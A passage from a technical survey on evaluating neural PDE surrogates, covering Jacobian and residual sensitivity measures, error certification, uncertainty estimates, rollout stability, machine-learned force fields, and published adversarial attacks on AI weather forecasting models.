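| 1 | 0.5 | 0.105 |

The singular value identifies the first input as the more damaging one to change, while the Jacobian-error measure identifies the second. Changing the second input by 0.1 does twice as much damage as changing the first by the same amount, but for a change of 1, the first does nearly five times as much damage as the second. The damage is equal at a change of about 0.2, so neither measure identifies the more damaging input for every size of change.

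The Jacobian-error measure can also be misleadingly small when the surrogate is accurate at the original input. The faulty surrogate described earlier wrongly adds 5 times the amount of a pattern d to its output. Its σ₁(H) is 5, and its error at a typical test input is 0.005, so ‖Hᵀe‖ is 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. For a perturbation of size 0.1, the measure predicts that half the squared error will increase by 0.0025, but it actually increases by about 0.13, roughly 50 times as much.

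Dividing the measure by the clean error helps in this case. The ratio ‖Hᵀe‖/‖e‖ is the fastest growth rate of the error itself rather than of its square. For the faulty surrogate it is 0.025/0.005 = 5, which correctly predicts a rise of 0.5. This works because the existing error has the same pattern as the error the attack adds. In the two-input example, the ratio is only 0.1 and still does not reveal the danger from the first input.

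If a surrogate's only fault is a constant offset, both ‖Hᵀe‖ and σ₁(H) are zero, however large the offset, so a tester also has to report the clean error.

The main advantage of the Jacobian-error measure is speed. It requires one backward pass through the surrogate and one through the solver, about the same computation as a single attack step. For Sun's Navier–Stokes problem, this takes about seven seconds per input, compared with six minutes for a 50-step attack. Power iteration multiplies by both H and Hᵀ in every round, so 20 rounds would take at least 20 times as long as one Jacobian-error calculation.

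The difference is greater if the software has already built the full matrix. With m outputs and n inputs, computing Hᵀe takes on the order of mn operations, and computing σ₁ exactly takes about min(m, n) times as many. For a Burgers problem with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, that is roughly a million operations compared with a billion.

### Testing the measures on trained surrogates

Sun compared both Jacobian measures with the results of full attacks on surrogates trained in different ways. For each training method, Sun averaged the measures over 25 inputs. On Burgers' equation, the attacks used the same inputs.

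| Further training on Burgers | Increase in loss under attack | ‖Hᵀe‖ | σ₁(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 0.463 | 2.37 |
| L1 attacks | 0.0058 | 0.316 | 1.70 |
| L2 attacks | 0.0056 | 0.343 | 1.86 |
| L3 attacks, full gradient | 0.0031 | 0.112 | 1.27 |
| Random changes, original targets | 0.0428 | 4.79 | 4.13 |
| Random changes, solver rerun | 0.0080 | 0.371 | 1.55 |

The Jacobian-error measure puts 14 of the 15 pairs of surrogates in the same order as the attack does, and the singular value puts 12 in that order. Full-gradient L3 training has the lowest value in every column, although its lead in singular value over the next-best method isn't statistically significant.

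All three columns also show that training on altered inputs while keeping the original solutions as targets is harmful. The loss increase under attack was nearly five times as large as with no further training, the Jacobian-error measure was ten times as large, and the singular value was 1.7 times as large. If the surrogate learned perfectly to ignore the changes, A would be zero near each training profile and H would equal −B, so the error would be as sensitive to the input as the solver is. The network's relative error was only 2.2% on training profiles but 12.9% on test profiles, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training solutions.

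The results for Darcy flow are quite different. Here, Sun measured the attack on 2,500 inputs from shifted distributions and the Jacobian measures on 25 inputs, most of them also from shifted distributions.

| Further training on Darcy flow | Increase in loss under attack (millionths) | ‖Hᵀe‖ (hundred-thousandths) | σ₁(H) (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.68 | 9.29 | 1.27 |
| L1 attacks | 3.93 | 9.92 | 1.82 |
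| L2 attacks | 3.57 | 9.23 | 1.75 |
| L3 attacks, full gradient | 1.70 | 6.16 | 2.35 |
| Residual attacks | 3.97 | 10.34 | 1.86 |
| Random changes, original targets | 3.69 | 9.11 | 1.73 |
| Random changes, solver rerun | 4.82 | 12.36 | 1.90 |

The singular value σ₁(H) is lowest for the surrogate with no further training, which has the largest increase under attack, and highest for the one with full-gradient L3 training, which has the smallest increase. A tester who chose the surrogate with the lowest σ₁(H) would therefore pick the most fragile one. Across all surrogates, σ₁(H) ranks only 9 of 21 pairs of surrogates in the same order as the attack, slightly worse than chance.

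The Jacobian-error measure does better, ordering 17 of 21 pairs correctly, but it also fails to identify the most fragile surrogate, the one with no further training. That surrogate has a middling value of 9.29, although its loss increase is twice that of any other, and it appears in three of the four wrongly ordered pairs.

One possible reason is that an attack on Darcy flow changes the permeability by 9 at every switched point, and a derivative may not predict the effect of such a large jump. The difference in test inputs may also contribute.

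Sun also compared the measures with attacks on 20 Navier–Stokes inputs at four budgets. Sun concluded from the experiments as a whole that the increase in loss under attack follows the Jacobian-error measure more closely than it follows the singular value, especially at small budgets.

The Jacobian-error measure is less reliable at larger budgets because it assumes that the loss increase is proportional to the budget. In the Burgers attacks described earlier, the loss increase grew by a factor of 24 when the budget grew by a factor of 8, from 0.125 to 1.0. Scaling up the result at the smallest budget would have predicted only a third of the increase at the largest. The measure may still help a tester choose which inputs to attack first, even where it can't predict how large their errors will be.

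### Effective perturbation dimension

Some attackers can change only a few inputs, such as the readings of one or two sensors. For this case, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* introduces the effective perturbation dimension, which measures how concentrated a surrogate's sensitivity is. Each column of the surrogate's Jacobian describes its response to one input. If sᵢ is the length of column i, then

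d = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

For column lengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1, d is 6²/12 = 3. It equals n if all n columns have the same length and 1 if only one column is nonzero.

The dimension also sets a minimum for the effect of the most sensitive input. Let s_max be the longest column and let S = √(s₁² + … + sₙ²) be the total sensitivity. Since no column is longer than s_max,

S² ≤ s_max (s₁ + … + sₙ)

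By the definition of d, the sum in brackets equals S√d. Dividing both sides by S√d gives

s_max ≥ S/√d

A small change of size ε in the most sensitive input therefore moves the prediction by at least about εS/√d. In the example, S is 3.46, so this lower bound is 2 per unit of input. The longest column has length 3.

For the four heat-exchanger surrogates, d ranges from 1.02 (POD-DeepONet) to 31.9, and is about 4 for S-DeepONet. At d = 1.02, the most sensitive input alone has at least 99% of the total sensitivity S, compared with a guaranteed minimum of only 18% at d = 31.9.

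These percentages don't show how large S is. Column lengths of 0.003, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 also give d = 3, although the prediction moves only a thousandth as far. The team therefore uses both d and the magnitude of the sensitivity to explain why attacks on three or more inputs succeeded more often on S-DeepONet than on POD-DeepONet, whose sensitivity is more concentrated. The team says POD-DeepONet's small set of fixed basis functions limits how far its prediction can move, while S-DeepONet responds more strongly.

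A high value of d doesn't necessarily mean that the sensitivity is spread evenly. One column of length 1 and 100 columns of length 0.054 give d ≈ 32, even though one input has far more influence than any other. The value also depends on the units of each input, so a tester should first scale each input by the largest change allowed in it.

Because d is calculated for one input at a time, it can completely miss a harmful pattern. Suppose the pattern d·x in the earlier faulty surrogate is spread evenly over all 1,024 grid points. The formula then gives 1,024 for the error operator, the highest possible value, although all the error comes from a single direction. A change of 0.1 at one point adds only about 1.6% error, while a change of the same size spread along the pattern adds 50%.

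The most serious limitation is that the team calculates d from the surrogate alone. In the heat exchanger, the velocities seem to depend very little on the heat flux, so the solver may also be sensitive mainly to one or two inlet settings. A perfect surrogate would then also have a low d, and POD-DeepONet's value of 1.02 might be close to correct.

Applying the same formula to the columns of H would separate error from correct sensitivity. Without solver derivatives, this would take one extra solver run for each of the 102 inputs, or about three to six days per operating condition at the solver speed given earlier.

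## What a whole-field error leaves out

The attacks and sensitivity measures described so far mostly reduce each error field to a single number, its L2 norm. That number can be small even when the prediction is badly wrong in one place. Suppose the solver returns the value 1 at all 10,000 points of a 100 × 100 grid, while the surrogate predicts 2 at four neighbouring points and 1 everywhere else. The error at those four points is 100%, but

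relative L2 error = √(4 × 1²) / √(10,000 × 1²) = 2/100 = 2%

More generally, an error of size p that covers a share s of such a field contributes p√s to the whole-field error. Refining the grid doesn't change this, because the faulty region still covers the same share.

Some users care only about a small region of the field. Suppose a component is at 300 K except at four points, where it reaches 900 K, and the surrogate predicts 500 K at those points. The relative L2 error is 2.7%, but the predicted peak temperature is 400 K too low.

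### Measures for local and physical errors

*PDEBENCH*, a benchmark for neural surrogates published in 2022, adds four measures to the usual whole-field errors: the maximum error, the error at the boundary, the error in a conserved total such as mass, and the error in low, middle and high frequency bands. The table applies these measures to four faults on the 100 × 100 grid, each with a relative L2 error of 2%.

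| Fault | Maximum error | Boundary error | Error in the total | Frequency of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% too high everywhere | 2% | 2% | 2% | Lowest only |
| 100% too high at 4 interior points | 100% | 0% | 0.04% | Mixed |
| 10% too high at the 396 boundary points | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | Mixed |
| 2% too high and too low at alternating points | 2% | 2% | 0% | Highest only |

Errors that cancel don't show up in the total, and the boundary error doesn't measure errors inside the domain. The maximum error can also make a small mistake look serious. If a surrogate places a sharp front, where the value drops from 1 to 0, one grid point too far along in a 1,000-point domain, the maximum error is 100%, even though the front is off by only a thousandth of the domain.

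The error in each frequency band is more informative when the tester compares it with the true field in that band. *Read, Write, Relax* (2026), a study of surrogates for flow through pipes and pumps, uses a ratio that is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the error has as much energy as the true field. Suppose the true field is a wave with one cycle and height 1, plus a ripple with 50 cycles and height 0.01. A surrogate that predicts the wave correctly but misses the ripple has a relative L2 error of only 1%, but its error in the high band is 100%.

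Slopes expose the same fault. The relative H1 error, one of the measures in *U-HNO* (2026), includes the error in the field's gradient:

relative H1 error = √( ‖F − G‖² + ‖∇F − ∇G‖² ) / √( ‖G‖² + ‖∇G‖² )

For the missing ripple, it is 44%. This matters to engineers who calculate stress from predicted displacement, because stress depends on the displacement's slope. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) warns that a whole-field error of about 1% doesn't guarantee accurate stress, lift or drag.

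Newer evaluations still tend to put a whole-field error first. In *AutoPDEBench*, Li, Wang and Sun (2026) had AI agents design surrogates for 25 difficult data sets. The main score is the root mean square error, and each data set has extra measures of physical consistency or practical usefulness. The agents keep the design with the best validation score, so if that score is the root mean square error, a local fault has little influence on which design they keep. *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics* (2026) combines the root mean square error with a comparison of frequency content and a check on global quantities. In one of its problems, that quantity is the total mass of two reacting chemicals. The reaction can change this total, so the check should compare the surrogate's total with the solver's at the same time, not with the starting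 value.

An attack can target any of these measures. If q is the quantity a user needs, such as peak temperature, the tester can search for the change δ that maximises

| q(F(x + δ)) − q(G(x + δ)) |

An attack that maximises the whole-field error may miss the input with the largest error in q, because a moderate error spread over the domain raises the whole-field error more than a large error at the hottest point does. If only underestimates of q are dangerous, the attack can maximise q(G) − q(F) instead.

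### The residual as a check without the solver

All these measures require the solver's output for the altered input. The residual doesn't, because it only tests whether the predicted field satisfies the governing equation. For some equations, a small residual guarantees a small error.

Take Darcy flow, and suppose that the predicted pressure p is exactly right on the boundary, where it is zero. Let u be the exact solution and e = p − u the error. The residual is

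r = f + ∇·(a∇p)

1. The exact solution satisfies f = −∇·(a∇u), so r = ∇·(a∇e).
2. Multiply both sides by −e and integrate over the domain. Because e is zero on the boundary, integration by parts gives ∫ a|∇e|² = −∫ r e.
3. If a_min is the lowest permeability, the left-hand side is at least a_min ‖∇e‖².
4. Define the dual norm ‖r‖* as the largest value of ∫ r v / ‖∇v‖ over all functions v that are zero on the boundary. The right-hand side is then at most ‖r‖* ‖∇e‖.
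5. Dividing by a_min ‖∇e‖ gives ‖∇e‖ ≤ ‖r‖* / a_min.

A similar argument gives a lower limit, so

‖r‖* / a_max ≤ ‖∇e‖ ≤ ‖r‖* / a_min

*A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban, 2025) uses a general form of this result. In the Darcy benchmark, the permeability is either 3 or 12, so the two limits differ by only a factor of 4. If the permeability ranged from 0.001 to 1,000, they would differ by a factor of a million, and the upper limit could be useless.

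To calculate the dual norm, a tester solves −∆w = r with w = 0 on the boundary and computes ‖∇w‖. On a square, this is a standard problem with fast solvers. For complicated shapes, Ernst and colleagues bound the norm from above using a simpler domain that encloses the original, and from below using a simpler domain inside it.

Most researchers use the ordinary L2 norm of the residual instead, which is easier to compute but can rank errors in the wrong order. Consider −u″ = f on a unit interval, and two predictions with different errors:

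| Error in the prediction | Height of the error | Height of the residual | Height of the error's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sin(πx) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 sin(100πx) | 0.001 | 99 | 0.31 |

The first error is 100 times as large as the second, but its residual is a hundredth as large, because computing the residual takes two derivatives, which magnify the finer detail in the second error. The dual norm of the residual is the same for both errors.

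This may explain a result from Sun's attacks on Darcy flow. In one search, Sun looked for inputs that maximised the squared residual, then measured the true error, L3, on those inputs.

| Switched points | L3 after maximising the residual | L3 after maximising L3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0245 | 0.0307 |
| 250 | 0.0245 | 0.0403 |
| 437 | 0.0244 | 0.0500 |
| 875 | 0.0245 | 0.0771 |

Allowing nearly nine times as many switches made no difference to the residual search, and at every budget it was weaker than maximising L1 or L2. Switching a point creates a sudden jump in permeability, which can produce a large residual nearby even if the pressure hardly changes. The search may have found these jumps instead of real errors. Sun gives a more general explanation, which is that a prediction can be locally consistent with the equation without being close to the solver's output.

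Sun couldn't calculate the residual for the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations because it contains a time derivative, and the surrogates don't output the solution at the closely spaced times needed to estimate that derivative.

### When the bound is too loose to use

Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, calculated guaranteed limits on the residual of small Fourier neural operators, then converted them into limits on the error. For −u″ = f on an interval of length L, the conversion is

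largest error ≤ (L²/8) × largest residual + largest boundary error

Each equation has its own constant in place of L²/8. The table compares the guaranteed limits with the errors Hsiang and colleagues measured against reference solutions, for one input per problem. The Burgers figures are L2 norms and the others are maximum values.

| Problem | Residual | Guaranteed limit on the error | Measured error | Limit divided by error |
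|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz | 0.28 | 18.0 | 0.00070 | 26,000 |

The Helmholtz problem is close to resonance, so a small force at the right frequency produces a very large wave. The error bound has to cover a residual concentrated at that frequency, so the constant that converts residual to error is about 64 instead of 1/8. The Helmholtz surrogate is the most accurate of the four, but its error bound is too loose to be useful. In chaotic flows, the constant grows exponentially with time.

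The residual also has to be small everywhere, including between the points where it was measured. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest squared residual of one published network was 0.0011 at 10,000 random points but 21.09 at a million. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) bounds the residual between points with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. For example, suppose the largest residual on a one-dimensional grid with spacing 0.01 is 0.1, and the residual changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Every location is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the residual can't exceed 0.1 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.125 anywhere.

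### Guaranteed limits from network verification

Attacks can set only a lower limit on the worst error. Network verification adds an upper one by proving a limit that no allowed input can exceed:

error found by attack ≤ true worst error ≤ proven limit

If the largest error found by the attack is close to the upper bound from the proof, the tester knows the worst error almost exactly. If the two are far apart, either the attack was weak or the proof was loose.

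Three common methods are easiest to compare on a tiny network, where ReLU again means replacing negative numbers with zero:

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

This network computes the absolute value of x, so its true maximum is 1.

- **Interval bound propagation** follows the range of each value through the network. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. The method ignores the fact that the two terms can't both be 1 at the same time.
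- **CROWN** replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. Here ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the method adds these, x cancels and the limit is exactly 1.
- **A Lipschitz bound** multiplies the largest singular values of the layers. Both layers have a value of √2, so the output can change by at most 2 per unit of input. The true figure is 1.

These overestimates compound from layer to layer. If each of eight layers doubled the limit, it would end up 256 times too high.

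Eiras and colleagues extended CROWN to derivatives so they could bound the residual of physics-informed networks. When the bound was too loose, they repeatedly split the domain where it was loosest. The table shows squared residuals, with computing times on a laptop.

| Equation | Hidden layers × units | Largest of a million samples | Proven limit | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
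| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

For the last two equations, the residual's sampled maximum and its proven upper limit agree to within about 1%, and both are large. The proven limits cover every point in space and time, but only for one problem, because these networks have no input function to alter. They don't limit the solution error, although Eiras and colleagues found that the two were correlated while a network was being trained on Burgers' equation.

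Hsiang and colleagues used verification to set limits on how a neural operator's output can change when its input function is altered. Their limits also cover changes between grid points, which ordinary verification ignores. For example, a ripple that is zero at every grid point doesn't show up on the grid but can change the input function's average. With changes of up to 0.001 at each position, the proven range of outputs was 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the range found by random sampling. An attack would probably have found a wider range, so the true gap may be smaller.

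These networks had only one or two Fourier layers and up to 16 channels. Hsiang and colleagues also tested a weather model with eight layers and 572.5 million parameters, but only for one fixed input, because the bounds for altered inputs loosen exponentially with depth. They proved that the model's predicted temperature was at most 47.240 °C anywhere in California; the highest prediction at the points they sampled was 47.194 °C. The proof took 3.6 hours on one graphics processor. It bounds the model's prediction but not the prediction's error relative to the actual weather.

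The proven ranges for altered inputs have a similar restriction, because they limit L1, the movement of the prediction, and not the attacked error L3. A limit on L3 follows from the triangle inequality:

L3 ≤ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ + ‖F(x) − G(x)‖ + ‖G(x) − G(x + δ)‖

For a perfect surrogate of the earlier solver G(x) = 2x and a change of 0.1, this limit is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, although L3 is zero. A tighter limit would have to account for how the surrogate and solver change together. One way would be to limit the residual over a set of altered inputs, but Hsiang and colleagues limited it only for fixed inputs.

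### Uncertainty estimates as warnings

Instead of limiting the error in advance, a surrogate can come with an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the user can run the solver whenever that estimate is high. There are several ways to produce one:

- An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. The spread of their predictions is the estimate.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and measures the spread.
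- A second network can learn to predict the size of the first one's error.

Conformal prediction turns any such estimate into an interval with a stated coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the correct answer. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* describes the procedure for a second network that estimates the error. The tester divides each true error on a separate calibration set by its predicted size. For 90% coverage with 200 calibration inputs, the tester takes the 181st smallest ratio and multiplies all future error estimates by it.

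The guarantee applies to new inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration set, and it holds on average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) shows that, under suitable conditions, the coverage for one particular set follows a Beta distribution. With 200 calibration inputs, the standard deviation is about two percentage points. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports 89.1% coverage for a 90% target with 200 calibration inputs, which is less than one standard deviation below the target.

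*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares the methods on four problems, again with a target of 90%.

| Problem | Dropout | Ensemble of three | Standard conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat conduction | 99.6% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Bending beam | 96.3% | 90.9% | 89.5% |
| Darcy flow | 82.2% | 82.1% | 90.1% |
| Navier–Stokes | 100% | 94.2% | 90.4% |

Intervals can have correct coverage without being wide where the errors are large. The same study tried using the residual to set the width of each interval. This worked on Darcy flow and Navier–Stokes, where a larger residual went with a larger error. On the bending beam, residual and error were unrelated, and on heat conduction a larger residual went with a smaller error.

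Coverage can also hide a local fault. The guarantee in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* applies to each grid point separately. On a field of 10,000 points, 90% coverage means that the true values at an average of 1,000 points fall outside their intervals, and the hottest point could be one of them.

The guarantee no longer applies under attack, because attacked inputs don't come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The surrogate described earlier, with a fault in one direction, had a typical error of 0.5% and an attacked error of 50%. A conformal interval of fixed width, calibrated on ordinary inputs, would allow for an error of only about 0.8%, even on the attacked input.

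Ensembles are more likely to detect unfamiliar inputs, because training forces the networks to agree on familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, trained Fourier neural operators on the heat equation with diffusivities from 1 to 5, then tested them on values from 7 to 8. Only the ensemble's uncertainty range contained the correct solution. Dropout and the other methods gave narrow ranges around wrong predictions. The ensemble scored 0.05 on a measure of how poorly the uncertainty tracks the error, while the others scored about 0.8.

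Dropout has the same weakness in other engineering models. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that dropout's intervals are often too narrow in regions without training data.

Even on ordinary inputs, ensembles estimate average error better than the error of a single prediction. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, trained about 46,000 networks of several designs. In one experiment, they trained 15 versions of each network on each of 50 data sets and checked whether the versions trained on one data set could predict the spread of errors across all 50. With enough output points, the estimates of average error were mostly within 10%. The estimates for individual test functions were often much further off, because networks trained on the same data all lack the information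 missing from it.

Mouli and colleagues tested shifted inputs, not adversarial ones. An attack is a harder test because it can search for inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake. A tester can check whether a warning still works under attack by maximising L3 while keeping the uncertainty estimate below the level that triggers the warning. If the search still finds large errors, the warning is unreliable for inputs chosen by an optimiser or an intruder. A check for unusual outputs, like the one in the heat-exchanger study, should be tested the same way.

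The tester should report how many bad predictions the warning flags and how many good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 predictions are bad, and the warning flags nine of them along with 5% of the good ones. The user then reruns the solver on about 59 inputs, about 50 of them unnecessarily. That still avoids about 94% of the solver runs, but one bad prediction goes unflagged.

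## Surrogates that feed on their own output

Many surrogates predict only a short time ahead. To reach a later time, a program feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input, a process called a rollout. A ten-day forecast made in six-hour steps takes 40 predictions.

A one-step test gives the surrogate correct states as inputs, but in a rollout only the first input is correct. Every later input contains the surrogate's own errors, which can push the rollout towards states unlike any in the training data.

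### How errors build up

Let F and G now each advance the state by one step. After n steps from the same starting state, the solver has reached uₙ and the surrogate ûₙ, so the rollout error is e(n) = ‖ûₙ − uₙ‖. Adding and subtracting F(uₙ) splits the next error into two parts:

ûₙ₊₁ − uₙ₊₁ = [F(ûₙ) − F(uₙ)] + [F(uₙ) − G(uₙ)]

The second bracket is the surrogate's one-step error on a correct state. Call its largest size η. The first bracket is the effect of the existing error on the next prediction. If F never enlarges the difference between two states by more than a factor L, this bracket is at most L e(n), so

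e(n+1) ≤ L e(n) + η

*Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (2026) uses the same argument. Starting from e(0) = 0 and applying the bound repeatedly gives

e(n) ≤ η (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The table shows this limit for η = 0.001.

| Amplification L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

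A one-step test measures η but not L. When L is 1.1, lowering η doesn't help much. Halving it delays the point where the limit passes 0.1 only from step 26 to step 32.

The true error can be far below the limit, because L describes the worst direction and errors can partly cancel. But in a chaotic system, where small differences grow exponentially, an accurate surrogate can't have a small L. If differences double every time unit and each step covers a tenth of a unit, L must be at least 2^0.1, or about 1.07. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) makes this point and also reports that further training on rollouts reduced the rollout error but made one-step predictions less accurate. Choosing a model by its one-step error could therefore favor the worse one for rollouts.

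Training can also directly target how the surrogate responds to changes. In *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026), networks trained to match both the solver's output and its derivatives accumulated error more slowly on a turbulent-flow problem.

### Measuring a rollout

The most direct measure is a plot of error against time. A tester can summarise the plot by the stability time, the first step at which the relative error exceeds a tolerance. For simulations that fail outright, the tester can instead set the tolerance to mark a physically impossible state.

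In a chaotic system, even an excellent surrogate eventually diverges from the solver's state, so for long rollouts the tester can compare long-run statistics, such as the average energy at each frequency or how often extreme events occur.

Another measure is drift in totals that should stay constant, such as mass. An error that looks harmless in one prediction can accumulate over many steps. For example, a surrogate that adds 0.01% to the mass at every step has added 10.5% after 1,000 steps. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (2026), a study of charge moving through a semiconductor model, reports one-step error, rollout error and charge-budget error separately. It also tracks the lowest predicted density, because a small negative density can distort every later step.

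Models can rank differently on these measures. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) compares neural operators with a generative model, which produces a plausible next state instead of an average one. The neural operators had lower errors only for the first few steps, then quickly lost fine detail. One of them couldn't complete a 320-frame rollout, while the generative model still produced plausible flows after 9,998 frames.

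Long-run statistics can hide errors too. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a chaotic two-dimensional flow and found surrogates that predicted about the right number of extreme events overall, but gave probabilities that were much too high or too low for particular starting states. These errors cancelled in the total.

### Errors hidden by the flow

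To see where rollout error comes from, the same team ran the solver for one step from each state that the surrogate had reached. This splits the error differently:

ûₙ₊₁ − uₙ₊₁ = [F(ûₙ) − G(ûₙ)] + [G(ûₙ) − G(uₙ)]

The first bracket is the local error, which compares the surrogate and the solver on the same input. It is the rollout version of L3, where the surrogate's own past errors change the input. The second bracket is the existing error after the correct dynamics have acted on it.

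Suppose the existing error is 0.10 and the solver's dynamics would shrink it to 0.06. If the surrogate adds a local error of −0.04, the total falls to 0.02. The rollout appears to improve even though the local error is twice the size of the remaining total.

Li, Song and colleagues found this kind of masking in trained networks. They started 256 rollouts from slightly different states in each of 48 test cases. A Fourier neural operator had the lowest rollout error of all the surrogates over the first 100 steps, but in three of the 48 cases some of its rollouts blew up after step 140. In the worst case, 50 of the 256 rollouts blew up. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 had almost the same rollout error as the 206 that stayed stable, but their local errors were consistently higher.

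Local error therefore gave a warning at least 40 steps before the failure, when rollout error gave none. Measuring local error takes one extra solver step per surrogate step, which is practical in a test but would cancel most of the time the surrogate saves in ordinary use.

Checking the network itself would take less computation. Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller report in *Intrinsic Instabilities and Generalization Challenges in Neural Partial Differential Equations* that the eigenvalues of a network's learned weights can indicate in advance whether it will be unstable on unfamiliar inputs. They studied networks built into the governing equations, so the method may not work for ordinary neural operators.

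### Force fields that fail in simulation

The mismatch between one-step accuracy and stability also appears in molecular dynamics. These simulations compute the force on every atom, move the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeat. A machine-learned force field replaces the slow quantum-mechanical calculation of the forces. The forces it predicts determine where the atoms will be at the next step, so its output affects its next input indirectly.

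In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested nine force fields in simulations of liquid water, each meant to last 500 picoseconds (500,000 steps). They counted a simulation as failed once the distances between atoms, averaged over one picosecond, were far outside the realistic range. The last column gives the error in the diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast molecules spread. The correct value is 2.3 in the same units. A dash means the simulations were too short to calculate the coefficient.

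| Force field | Force error (meV/Å) | Average stable time (ps) | Diffusion error (10⁻⁹ m²/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | – |
| GemNet-dT | 1.3 | 7 | – |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | – |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.18 |
| PaiNN | 5.1 | 12 | – |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.04 |
| SchNet | 9.5 | 232 | 1.90 |
| ForceNet | 10.9 | 7 | – |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 2.23 |

GemNet-dT, DimeNet and NequIP have almost the same force error, but their simulations stay stable for 7, 30 and 500 picoseconds respectively. GemNet-T has the lowest force error and fails after a twentieth of the planned time. Neither training it on nine times as much data nor shortening the time step made it stable.

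Stability alone isn't enough either. SphereNet completed every simulation, but its diffusion error is nearly as large as the correct value.

Fu and colleagues trace the failures to arrangements of atoms missing from the training data. A small error moves the atoms into such an arrangement, the network predicts an extreme force, and the simulation collapses soon afterwards.

The mismatch depends on the material. In a solid lithium conductor, where atoms move more slowly, most force fields completed the simulation, and those with lower force errors generally predicted diffusion better. Force fields have also changed since 2022, so the table isn't a guide to current models.

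### Attacks on weather forecasts

AI weather models are the most widely used surrogates of this kind, and their inputs come from many outside organisations. Several teams have shown that small, deliberate changes to these inputs can make the forecasts very wrong.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that produces a range of possible forecasts. The researchers altered the gridded estimate of the atmosphere two days before the target time, for 100 cities in 2022. They allowed a noise increase of at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the usual gap between a short forecast and the final estimate of the atmosphere. At that limit, the average effects on the forecast were:

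| Quantity | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | +24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | +221 mm |

About a third of the attack budget was enough to make the model predict extreme wind or heat. A statistical test given the exact level of normal noise would have detected only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks. But the researchers changed the grid directly, whereas an intruder who controlled one satellite could change only some of the measurements used to produce it.

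In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked FourCastNet, another AI model, and made its 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the conditions expected after 120 hours. When they altered only temperatures over South America, the forecast there changed but didn't fully match the target.

They emphasise that their changes were smaller in total than random noise that FourCastNet tolerates, but this comparison is misleading because the noise covered all 20 weather variables worldwide and each attack changed only one. The total change was 0.105 times the noise for the South American attack and 0.565 times for the worldwide temperature attack. At the points the attacks altered, however, the typical change was about 2 and 2.5 times the noise level, respectively. The attacks may still be far more damaging than noise, but a fair comparison would use noise of the same size in the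 same places.

Other attacks aim for a particular false forecast. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos et al., 2025) describes an attack that redirected the predicted path of Hurricane Maria in a ten-day forecast from Google's GraphCast model. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib et al., 2025) scores such attacks on how closely the forecast matches the attacker's target, how little it changes elsewhere and how natural the altered input looks. These scores describe the threat to users, but they don't show whether the altered input would also have misled a physics-based model.

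### Separating fragility from chaos

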